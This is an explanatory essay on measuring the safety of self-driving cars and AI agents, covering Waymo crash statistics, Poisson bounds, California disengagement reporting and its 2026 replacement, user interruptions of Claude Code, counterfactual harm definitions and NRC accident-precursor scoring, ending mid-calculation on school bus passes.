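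The objection that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers is harder to answer. Waymo argues, fairly, that the average is the right comparison for measuring its effect on the roads as they are. But that comparison doesn't show that the cars outperform a sober, attentive driver, and there is no public mileage data for such drivers. The baseline also ignores the time of day, although people crash more often late at night.

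The size of the reduction also depends on which outcome is counted. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier study covering 7.1 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found an 85% reduction in injury crashes but only a 55% reduction in crashes reported to the police. Averages also hide differences between kinds of crash. In the 2026 data, Waymo had 95% fewer airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the baseline, but only 41% fewer rear-end airbag crashes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman argued that such "risk hot-spots" matter for public acceptance even when the overall rate is good. The school buses are a clear example.

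### How much a small count can prove

Three crashes is a small number, and with the same cars and a little more or less luck it could have been one or six. The Poisson distribution describes this kind of luck for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the expected number of events is m, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

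A 95% Poisson interval contains the values of m, the expected number of crashes, that fit the observed count reasonably well. For three crashes, it runs from 0.62 to 8.8. If m were 0.62, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more crashes, and the same chance of seeing three or fewer if m were 8.8. Dividing these limits by 271.3 million miles gives a rate between 0.002 and 0.032 crashes per million miles. Even the top of that range is less than a sixth of the human baseline of 0.21, so the baseline would have to be badly wrong to account for the difference.

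The more familiar method, based on the normal distribution, takes the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. For three crashes, that gives a range from −0.4 to 6.4, which includes impossible negative values.

These intervals also help prevent false alarms about worsening safety. Waymo's injury rate was 0.41 per million miles in the comparison by Kusano and colleagues and 0.67 in the 2026 data. The earlier rate came from only three crashes and has an interval of about 0.09 to 1.2, so the later rate is well within it.

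When n trials produce no failures, the *rule of three* gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. If the failure rate were higher than that, n trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time.

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in three places because it had none in any of them. Under the rule of three, these identical results should be read differently.

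| Place | Miles (millions) | Crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound per million miles | Human baseline per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta area | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The evidence is strong in Los Angeles. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have recorded no events about 15% of the time, so the 100% reduction there is weak evidence. Austin is borderline. The rule of three allows a 5% chance of error on one side, while the intervals Waymo uses allow 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 3.7/n. With Waymo's intervals, Austin's upper bound is 0.175, just above the baseline.

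The rule also applies to failures without harm. If a fleet met 300 stopped school buses after a software fix and passed none of them illegally, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 100. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 encounters without an illegal pass.

### What the miles have settled since 2016

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their fatality rate was no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By an exact version of the rule of three, the distance is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

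Measuring a death rate close to the human one, to within 20%, would take even more driving, about 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety".

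Waymo has more or less driven enough miles to detect an improvement in injuries. Kalra and Paddock estimated that detecting a 20% improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles. Waymo has driven well beyond that, and its improvement is about 82%, which takes far fewer miles to detect. The remaining doubts are about the baseline.

Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. Its 271.3 million miles fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required, and their figure assumes that nobody dies. At the human rate they used, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just count as evidence.

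*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND's 2016 report and others for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the normal distribution. It also matters little for a 20% improvement, because there would be dozens of fatal failures to analyze. But it is correct for large improvements. The report's formula implies that cars 80% safer than people could be shown to be safer in about 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed for cars that never kill anyone. The report also ignored work on the same problem in aerospace from almost a quarter of a century earlier, as Ladkin (2025) complained in the mailing-list discussion.

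A more serious problem is that all these calculations treat the miles as if the same software version had driven them all. Koopman's objection about earlier versions applies here too. Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool versions, and that splitting the data would leave too little for each version to draw conclusions. Both are right, because pooled miles show how safe the service has been but can't rule out a new fault in the latest release.

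The count starts again from zero with each release. At two million miles a week, the rule of three requires about seven weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that a new version beats the human baseline of 0.21, and more than two and a half years without a death to reach 275 million miles. The release that caused the school bus problem lasted less than three months. Testing one version at a time therefore requires events that happen much more often than serious crashes, so engineers look for harmless surrogate measures that can predict those crashes.

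## Reading disengagements and other human takeovers

Human takeovers are harmless events that could help predict serious crashes, since they happen far more often. However, a takeover reflects a person's decision as well as the system's behavior, and most published figures don't separate the two. A test driver may grab the wheel because the car is about to do something dangerous, because the driver is nervous, or because the test plan calls for it.

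### What California's reports recorded

In 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began requiring every company with a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads to file an annual report of its test miles and the place and circumstances of each disengagement. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, a disengagement meant that the automated driving switched off because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. In a car without a driver, it meant that someone had to deactivate the technology for safety.

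The reports left out a lot of driving. Companies didn't have to include simulations or tests on private roads or in other states, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The reports also left out all driving under a deployment permit, which lets a company run a service for the public. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or about 22 million a year. Its test reports for the last full year covered only about 3.3 million miles.

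From December 2024 to November 2025, all the companies together drove more than 9 million test miles, twice the 4.5 million of the year before (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025). Cars with no driver covered nearly half of the miles, up from about 12%. This makes the two years hard to compare, because nobody was sitting in those cars ready to take over.

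Waymo reported 174 disengagements, so its rate was

3,346,709 miles / 174 disengagements = 19,234 miles per disengagement

or 52 disengagements per million miles. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had less than one crash that killed or seriously injured someone, going by the baseline in the previous section.

Journalists used disengagement figures to rank companies. Crowe (2019), in *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust*, declared Waymo the leader in a year when 48 companies reported test miles. Waymo announced that it had improved from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement, though Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic". The rankings lasted because there was little else to use. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports a selective snapshot, but also the only standardized measure of the technology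 available to the US public.

Most companies called disengagement reports misleading, according to The Robot Report, but some still advertised good results. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, announced that it had averaged 28,520 miles per "reportable" disengagement in 2020, and more than 60,000 in the second half of the year. In August 2023, its cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency responders. That October, one dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another car's driver had knocked the person into its path. The software had changed in the three years since 2020, and the 2020 figure may have been accurate, but it described cars with a person ready to take over. Freezing at an intersection is a much bigger problem when there is no test driver in the car to drive on.

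### Why a better rate can hide a more dangerous car

The number of takeovers in a report depends on the roads, the drivers and the company's paperwork as well as on the software.

recorded takeovers = difficult situations × share in which the driver takes over × share the company reports

Suppose two companies test identical cars for 100,000 miles each. Each company's cars get into 100 difficult situations, and in 10 of these the car would do something dangerous if left alone. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts. They do so 80 times and prevent all 10 dangerous actions. The second company tells its drivers to wait until they are sure they need to take over. They do so only 20 times and prevent nine.

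| | Takeovers | Miles per takeover | Dangerous actions on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious drivers | 80 | 1,250 | 0 |
| Patient drivers | 20 | 5,000 | 1 |

The second company looks four times better, but its testing was more dangerous. A company could quickly raise its ranking by changing its instructions to drivers, without improving the software.

Routes affect the rate in the same way. A car may meet one difficult situation in 1,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and dozens over the same distance downtown. A company should move its tests to harder streets once the easy ones go well, but its rate will usually get worse when it does.

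Definitions also varied, because each company decided what counted as a disengagement, as The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the 2023 figures. The state itself gave two definitions. The one in the legislators' paper covers only failures of the technology and takeovers that safety required. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that used the broad definition would have reported many more disengagements than one that used the narrow definition. Cruise's use of the word "reportable" suggests that the company left some disengagements out.

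The count also gives all takeovers equal weight, although some are much more serious than others. In October 2021, a small rounding error caused the driving system in a Pony.ai test car to shut off, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. In a table of disengagements, that shutdown would count the same as a driver taking over early to avoid roadworks.

Takeovers are still useful to the engineers who run the tests, because they know the routes and the drivers' instructions and can examine each case. For example, they can simulate what the car would have done if the driver had waited. Outsiders who see only an annual total have almost none of this information.

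### The 2026 rules

On 28 April 2026, the DMV stopped requiring disengagement reports. Companies now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". During testing, companies report the time, location and cause of each failure every month. They choose the cause from a list that includes software, hardware, weather and the actions of other road users.

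The DMV's stated reason was that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons, which don't show that the system failed. It concluded that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had made the same argument in their comments and collectively opposed expanding the reports.

The DMV was right that the old counts were a poor measure of safety, but the narrower category may leave out some of the most informative takeovers. Suppose a Waymo car being tested in California had started to drive past a stopped school bus, as the cars in Austin did, and the test driver had braked in time. Under the old definition, Waymo would have had to report the takeover because it was necessary for safety. Under the new one, the company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned, because the software was operating as programmed. The DMV might disagree, since the category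 also covers degraded performance, but a system that drives smoothly and makes one terrible decision doesn't fit the definition well.

Companies and cities complained that the new category was unclear. Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks, called it vague and worried that it might bring back disengagement reports under another name. San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA (2025), feared that it would be even worse than the old term because it "appears to be entirely subjective". Waymo wanted to report only failures likely to end a trip immediately, and Nuro, a robotaxi developer, wanted to leave out planned disengagements and test scenarios. The DMV refused to narrow the category further because companies might then leave out dangerous failures. A board member of San Francisco's taxi workers' alliance wanted to keep disengagement reports as a useful sign of how the cars perform.

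Kodiak also suggested that the DMV rely mainly on crash reports. The DMV replied that crash data come too late and leave out near misses. This is a good argument, but it equally supports collecting reports of precautionary takeovers, which the DMV had just stopped doing.

The new rules add other kinds of events, each with its own blind spot.

| Report | What triggers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
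| System failure | A test driver takes over because of a malfunction | Bad decisions by a system that works as designed |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane, and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Long waits for remote advice, if the car then drives on |
| Braking event | A test car brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, and slows by at least 3 meters per second | Hard braking on roads with a speed limit below 35 mph |
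| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer reports a traffic violation | Violations that no officer sees |

Immobilizations are probably the most valuable addition. The DMV used to learn of them from social media and the news, as it did when a power cut in San Francisco stranded Waymo cars in December 2025. Companies now have to report how long each car was stuck, whether it blocked emergency vehicles or rail tracks, and whether several cars got stuck at once. The requirement also covers cars in public service, which the disengagement reports never covered. A company can't improve the figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, because the cars have no test drivers.

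The company could still improve the figure by how it interpreted the definition. SFMTA objected that a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for remote help without the company classing it as unable to continue. The agency also asked who decides whether a lane is "active", giving the example of the pavement in front of a fire station when no fire engine is using it.

The city's objection to the braking rule is even stronger. Apart from freeways, almost no street in San Francisco has a limit of 35 mph or more, so the agency expected companies would probably report no braking events there. The DMV kept the threshold because it considers sudden braking more dangerous on fast roads and didn't want a large volume of low-speed data. But pedestrians are mostly on the slower streets, so a low count for San Francisco won't measure how often the cars brake hard for people on foot.

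Companies must also report their miles monthly during testing, and quarterly once they are in public service. Those miles provide a denominator for failure rates among the cars that matter most. San Francisco asked for the miles by county and large city, but the DMV didn't require it, so nobody can use these reports to calculate a rate for downtown streets alone. The public may not see the individual reports either, because the DMV told several cities that publishing them could expose confidential business information and that it may publish aggregate data instead. With only totals, outsiders couldn't check how a company had classified its failures.

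### The evaluation contract

The DMV described its old reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but people used them to compare companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mistake is common with deployed AI systems. Some people collect data to monitor a system or comply with a rule, and others later treat the data as a test of which system is best.

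They describe four ways in which the data and the claim can fail to match:

- **Construct:** the event isn't the quality that people want to know about. A disengagement is not the same thing as unsafe driving.
- **Exposure:** the denominator is missing, or doesn't measure the opportunity to fail.
- **Domain:** the conditions in the data differ from the conditions in the claim, as when results from sunny suburbs support a claim about city centers in winter.
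- **Capture:** the way people log and classify events creates differences that have nothing to do with the systems.

Lin and colleagues discuss a related governance problem alongside capture. The company that runs a system usually has the best data on it but also has a stake in the result. Excluding the company would often make a good evaluation impossible, so Lin and colleagues recommend openness about methods and outside replication where feasible.

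Their remedy is an *evaluation contract*, a written statement of what must be true for the data to support the claim. The evaluator starts with the claim and works out what evidence it needs, instead of starting with whatever data are available.

In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog ranked three companies using the DMV's last full year of data and argued that Nuro's cars were not ready to carry passengers for Uber.

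| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The contract would begin with the claim that Nuro's cars are less fit to carry passengers than the other two companies'. To support it, the evaluator would have to show that takeovers during tests predict danger in service, which is the construct problem. The ranking offers no evidence of this. It puts Zoox about three times ahead of Waymo, although Waymo was carrying more than a million passengers a month in California and has a long crash record to judge it by.

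The exposure is also doubtful. The three companies' miles add up to about 4.7 million, which is roughly half of the state's total and close to the approximately 4.8 million that all companies drove with a test driver on board, so the table may leave out driverless tests. Even if it is complete, it doesn't show how many difficult situations each company's cars met, or compare the companies' routes (domain) or their definitions of a disengagement (capture). As for governance, the companies reported on themselves, and Consumer Watchdog was campaigning against a ballot measure that Uber had proposed.

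Consumer Watchdog wrote in its headline that Nuro "could not go 700 miles without human intervention", but 646 miles was the average distance between takeovers, not the maximum. If takeovers happened at random at that rate, about a third of 700-mile stretches would have none.

The analysis is more reliable when it compares Nuro's results across years. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and the number of disengagements rose from 103 to 244 although the cars drove less. The change is far too large to be luck, and one company is more likely to have kept the same definition from year to year than three companies are to have shared one. The software may have become worse, or Nuro may have moved to a new vehicle, harder streets or stricter instructions for drivers. The change is a good reason to investigate, though these figures can't identify the cause.

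Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the contract is only a concept so far, and it doesn't specify how large a mismatch has to be to invalidate a comparison. Almost any real data would fail a strict version. The contract becomes more useful if the evaluator also asks how large the mismatch would have to be to reverse the result. Caution alone would explain the gap between Waymo and Zoox if Waymo's drivers took over about three times as often as Zoox's in the same situations, which is easy to believe. To explain the gap between Nuro and Waymo, Nuro's drivers would have to take over about 30 times as often as Waymo's. That is harder to believe, although differences in routes and definitions could multiply the effect of caution.

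### When users interrupt AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. Its users can take over much as test drivers do, by interrupting the agent, correcting it or refusing it permission to take a step. Developers can easily count these events, but they may mistake the count for a failure rate.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows why human takeovers shouldn't be read as failures. The company measured how often users interrupted Claude Code, its agent for programmers, during a turn, which is the work the agent does in response to one message. New users interrupted about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. If every interruption counted as a failure, the agent would appear to fail nearly twice as often for experienced users as for new ones.

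A change in supervision is a more likely explanation. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it starts, so they have little need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to interrupt it to stop a mistake. Experienced users may also notice mistakes sooner, or give the agent harder work.

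Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. Users stopped the agent because it was slow, because they already had enough help, or because they had changed their minds about what they wanted. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only about a third of the interruptions, and the missing context may have been their own fault.

Fewer interventions can be a good sign if other evidence also suggests that the agent has improved. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more likely that they intervened less because the agent had improved, although growing trust could explain part of the fall.

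Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. An evaluator should count these pauses separately from user interruptions, just as the DMV's later reports showed whether the driver or the system had started a disengagement. Otherwise an agent that checks before deleting a file will look worse than one that deletes it without asking.

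Closer supervision can make an agent's behavior look worse. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10 of every 100 turns. One user glances at the screen now and then and interrupts two of the mistakes. Another watches closely and interrupts eight. The agent looks four times worse in the second user's log, even though that user let through only two mistakes, compared with the first user's eight.

Telling these cases apart requires reviewing turns that nobody interrupted. Suppose users interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns, and 50 of those interruptions correct real mistakes. Reviewers then check 100 of the other 910 turns, chosen at random, and find three more mistakes. That suggests users missed about 27 mistakes, so the agent made about 77 and users caught about 65% of them. The estimate is rough because reviewers found only three mistakes. The number missed could be from about 6 to 80, and the share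 caught from about 40% to 90%. But the estimate separates the agent's failure rate from the users' vigilance, which the interruption rate alone can't do. Automated monitoring can extend the check to many more turns, as long as people also test how many mistakes the monitor misses.

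## Estimating the harm a failure could have caused

Rates and takeover records show how often a system fails, but not how much damage the failures could have done. To estimate that damage, an assessor has to compare what happened with an alternative that didn't happen. The estimate depends heavily on which alternative the assessor picks, and people often pick one without noticing.

### Equal averages, different harm

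Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing how well off a person is after an action with how well off they would have been after a default action, such as a doctor giving no treatment. For an action with a known outcome, the harm is

harm = Σ P(y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, and y* is an outcome that could have followed the default action. P(y*) is the probability that it would have followed, given everything known about the case, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The sum is over all possible y*. The "max" leaves out the cases in which the default would have been worse for the person. Those cases count as benefit, which has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

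Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The table shows what happens to 100 patients, assuming treatment 2 is equally likely to kill those who would have recovered on their own and those who would not.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have died untreated, but survive | 30 | 40 |
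| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |
| Would have survived untreated, and survive | 50 | 40 |
| Would have survived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Total survivors | 80 | 80 |

The *average treatment effect*, a standard measure in medical trials, is the average outcome with a treatment minus the average outcome without it. Here it is 30 extra survivors per 100 patients for both treatments, although treatment 2 kills 10 people who would have lived and treatment 1 kills nobody. Richens and colleagues prove that the average treatment effect always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, which is 30 − 0 for treatment 1 and 40 − 10 for treatment 2. A doctor who considers causing a death worse than failing to prevent one can subtract an extra penalty for harm, and any penalty above zero favors treatment 1.

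Similarly, two versions of driving software could injure the same number of people in a year, even if one injures several people whom a human driver would have spared and offsets those injuries by avoiding others.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A trial that counted only survivors would find 80 per 100 with either treatment and 50 per 100 without, and those figures are consistent with any number of people harmed from 0 to 20 per 100. To narrow the range, the assessor needs a causal model, an account of how the treatment produces its effects. Watching an AI system's choices can't replace such a model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer can't determine from behavior alone how much harm a system's internal model predicts from its decisions.

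### Choosing the default

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default level of well-being. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level and worse off than under some available alternative. The level depends on what the person can reasonably expect. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Reasonable people will disagree about the level in harder cases, but Beckers and colleagues count it as an advantage that their definition makes clear what the disagreement is about.

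Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, also measure how much harm there was. They take the lower of the default level and the person's well-being under the alternative, then subtract the person's actual well-being. If several alternatives were available, they use the one that gives the largest harm.

This changes the results for the two treatments. If patients can expect a cure, treatment 2 harms 20 in every 100, because it directly kills all 20, including the 10 whom the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 1 harms 16, because it fails to save 20 patients and treatment 2 would have cured 80% of them. Beckers and colleagues object to using "no treatment" as the default because a doctor who refused to treat anybody would then harm nobody, even though half the patients would die.

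The objection is good, but their own method has an awkward consequence. If treatment 2 went off the market, the harm from treatment 1 would fall from 16 to zero, because there would no longer be a better alternative. Likewise, an AI system's measured harm could rise when a competitor released a safer system. That may be reasonable for a buyer choosing between the two, but it would make a chart of the system's safety over time misleading.

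Who seems to be at fault can also depend on the list of alternatives. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, an automated car detects a stationary car that it will hit in eight seconds. The manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert its driver, Bob, and steers into a safety fence, which injures him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured Bob much more, so if that was the only alternative, the manufacturer can argue that the car harmed Bob but was justified. Bob says that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he's right and the list includes an alert, the car did worse than it could have. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, but their analysis shows that it is about which options belong on the list.

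### A different action or different luck

Both definitions give zero harm for each of the illegal school bus passes in Austin. No student had a reported injury, so none would have been physically better off if the car had stopped. Zero is a correct measure of the injuries the passes caused, but it doesn't show how dangerous the passes were.

The assessor measures how dangerous a failure was by holding the failure fixed and varying the circumstances. The car still passes the bus, but a child might be in the way, and the car might or might not brake in time. The assessor weights each possibility by its likelihood, because assuming the worst at every step would make almost any failure look fatal. The result is the conditional harm probability and the severity. Measuring the harm a system caused compared with an alternative instead requires holding the circumstances fixed and varying the action.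 The street and the children stay the same, but the car stops, or a human drives it.

These two comparisons are easy to confuse, and they can lead to different conclusions. In the lending example, clerks catch 25 of the system's 30 monthly mistakes. Before the lender bought the system, staff wrongly approved 40 loans a month and the clerks caught 35. Five bad loans a month got through either way, so replacing the staff with the system caused no extra harm. But if the lender now dismissed the clerks, it would make 30 bad loans a month instead of five. The comparison with the staff is the right one for deciding whether to buy the system, and the comparison without the clerks for deciding whether to keep them.

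Engineers have developed several ways to estimate what would have happened without luck or a safeguard. Three of the most useful are re-simulating takeovers, converting impact speeds into injury risks, and calculating how close a nuclear plant came to an accident.

### Re-simulating a takeover

When a test driver takes over from an automated car, nobody sees what the car would have done next. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo estimates this.

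1. Engineers load the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover into a simulator, along with its sensor recordings, and let the driving software continue.
2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with another road user, assuming that everyone else moved as they did in reality.
3. If it does, they replace the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have reacted, including the reaction time and the ability to brake or swerve.
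4. They check again for contact, and estimate how severe it would have been from the speed, the angle and the object.

The model of human reactions prevents false collisions in the simulation. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the test driver takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulated car kept slowing while the car behind followed its recorded path, the simulation would show a collision, although a real driver would probably have slowed down too.

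Schwall and colleagues used the software that each car was running at the time of the takeover. A newer version would have looked better, but engineers had already used the same takeovers to improve it, so they would not have been a fair test.

The study covered 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area in 2019 with test drivers, and 65,000 miles in 2019 and 2020 without them. It counted every contact, however slight, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Waymo classed 18 of the 47 contacts as actual and 29 as simulated. Two of the 29 really happened, but the test drivers made them milder. The drivers prevented the other 27, or 57% of all the contacts. Without the drivers, the cars would have had about 7.6 contacts per million miles instead of 3.2.

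The same study shows that takeovers rarely prevent contact. In more than 99.9% of them, the simulator found that no contact would have occurred without the takeover. Since 27 did prevent contact, there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers in total, or at least one every 230 miles or so. Re-simulation can identify the few that prevented contact.

None of the 47 contacts, real or simulated, was severe enough to be likely to cause a life-threatening injury. Eight were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. Five of those eight happened only in the simulator because test drivers had prevented them on the road. Another road user broke a rule or made a mistake in nearly all 47 contacts, including the eight most severe. That affects who was to blame, but it doesn't make injuries less likely.

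### Turning impact speed into injury risk

A simulator can estimate how fast a car would hit someone, but the assessor still has to convert the speed into a probability of injury. An *injury-risk curve* does this. Researchers collect crashes for which they know both the impact speed and the outcome, then fit an S-shaped curve to them. A common choice is the logistic curve:

P(injury) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v − m) / s))

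Here v is the impact speed, m is the speed at which half of the people hit would suffer the injury, and s controls how gradually the risk rises. A made-up curve for serious pedestrian injuries, with m = 30 mph and s = 6 mph, gives these risks.

| Impact speed | Probability of serious injury |
|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3.4% |
| 20 mph | 16% |
| 30 mph | 50% |
| 40 mph | 84% |

The curve shows why braking is valuable even when it comes too late to prevent a collision. A car that slows from 30 to 20 mph before it hits someone cuts the risk of serious injury by about two-thirds. In one of Waymo's simulated collisions, a truck ran a stop sign and the car braked from 44 to 31 mph before impact. An assessor who recorded only "collision" or "no collision" would miss the effect of that braking.

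Schwall and colleagues used broad severity classes instead of a continuous curve. They estimated how abruptly each vehicle's speed would change and in what direction, then assigned the collision to one of four classes. The second-lowest class begins where the chance of at least a minor injury reaches 10%. Classes make a report easier to read, but they hide differences. A collision with a 9% chance of a minor injury goes into the class for "no injury expected", even though 10 such collisions would injure about one person.

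Injury-risk curves also have two problems that matter for school buses. Crash records tend to leave out minor collisions in which nobody was hurt, so low speeds look more dangerous than they are. A curve based mostly on adults may also be wrong for a six-year-old, whose head is closer to the height of a car's hood.

### How the nuclear regulator scores a close call

For more than 40 years, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated how close power plants came to disaster. A review committee recommended in 1978 that the NRC learn more from operating experience. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The program takes the failures that occurred in an event and calculates the probability that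 they would have led to core damage, in which the reactor fuel overheats.

The calculation starts from a risk model of the plant, which contains the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage and the probability of each failure. The analyst sets everything that failed during the event to "failed" and leaves the rest at its usual probability. In a much simplified plant, two backup generators can each run the cooling system when outside power fails. Each generator fails 5% of the time, and if both fail, the operators restore power too late 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, a loss of outside power leads to core damage with a probability of

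0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025

If one generator was broken on the day, its probability of failure becomes 1:

1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

The reactor may have avoided damage because the other generator started, but the event had a one in 200 chance of ending in core damage. This chance is called the *conditional core damage probability*.

The NRC uses a slightly different measure when equipment was broken but no event required it. Suppose the generator was broken for 30 days and outside power fails once every 20 years on average. The chance of losing power during those 30 days is about 0.0041, and the broken generator raises the probability of core damage after a power loss by 0.00475. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about 0.00002, or one in 50,000. This measure, the *increase in core damage probability*, could also apply to an AI fault that existed for several weeks before it caused any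 failures.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives three thresholds, which apply to both measures.

| Label | Minimum probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Precursor | 10⁻⁶, or one in a million |
| Important precursor | 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 |
| Significant precursor | 10⁻³, or one in 1,000 |

The lowest threshold, one in a million, can be higher for events set off by something such as a reactor shutdown or a power loss. For these, the NRC works out the probability of core damage if that plant permanently lost its main cooling water supply or its steam condenser, and uses that figure as the threshold if it is above one in a million. This keeps routine shutdowns out of the record, but it can also mean that an event at one plant counts as a precursor while a more dangerous event at another does not. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual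 Report* (2025) excludes a transformer fire at the Waterford plant with a core damage probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶, because Waterford's threshold was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, but includes a power loss at a South Texas reactor with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶.

Most reports never reach a detailed calculation. Plant operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, and a first screening removed 141. Analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. An inspection revealed a tenth that no operator had reported. For the difficult cases, the analyst adjusts the plant's risk model, calculates the risk assuming the crew repaired nothing, and then considers which repairs were realistic. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

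How much credit an estimate gives for repairs can greatly change the result. During a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, workers kept the reactor cool with improvised fixes. In 1982, the NRC estimated a 39% chance of core damage if another fire disabled the same amount of equipment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. The group pointed out that a single mistake could have used up the little time the workers had.

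The results also show why counting close calls isn't enough. The NRC found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. Eliminating 20 of the smaller precursors would have cut the count by 27% but the total risk by only about 10%.

### The school bus calculation

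An analyst outside Waymo has nothing like the NRC's plant models, but even a crude calculation can show which facts matter most. For a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus,

P(serious injury) = P(child in the path) × P(car fails to stop, if a child is there) × P(serious injury, if it hits the child)

All the inputs below are illustrative. In one of the first 19 documented passes in Austin, a student was still in the road, though no longer in front of the car, so 5% is a reasonable upper value for the chance that a child is in the path, and 2% is a reasonable middle value. There are no public figures for how often a Waymo car would fail to stop for a child beside a bus, so the range is wide, from 0.1% to 10%, with 1% in the middle. The injury risks come from the made-up curve above, for impact speeds of 10, 20 and 30 mph after any braking.

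With the middle values, the probability is

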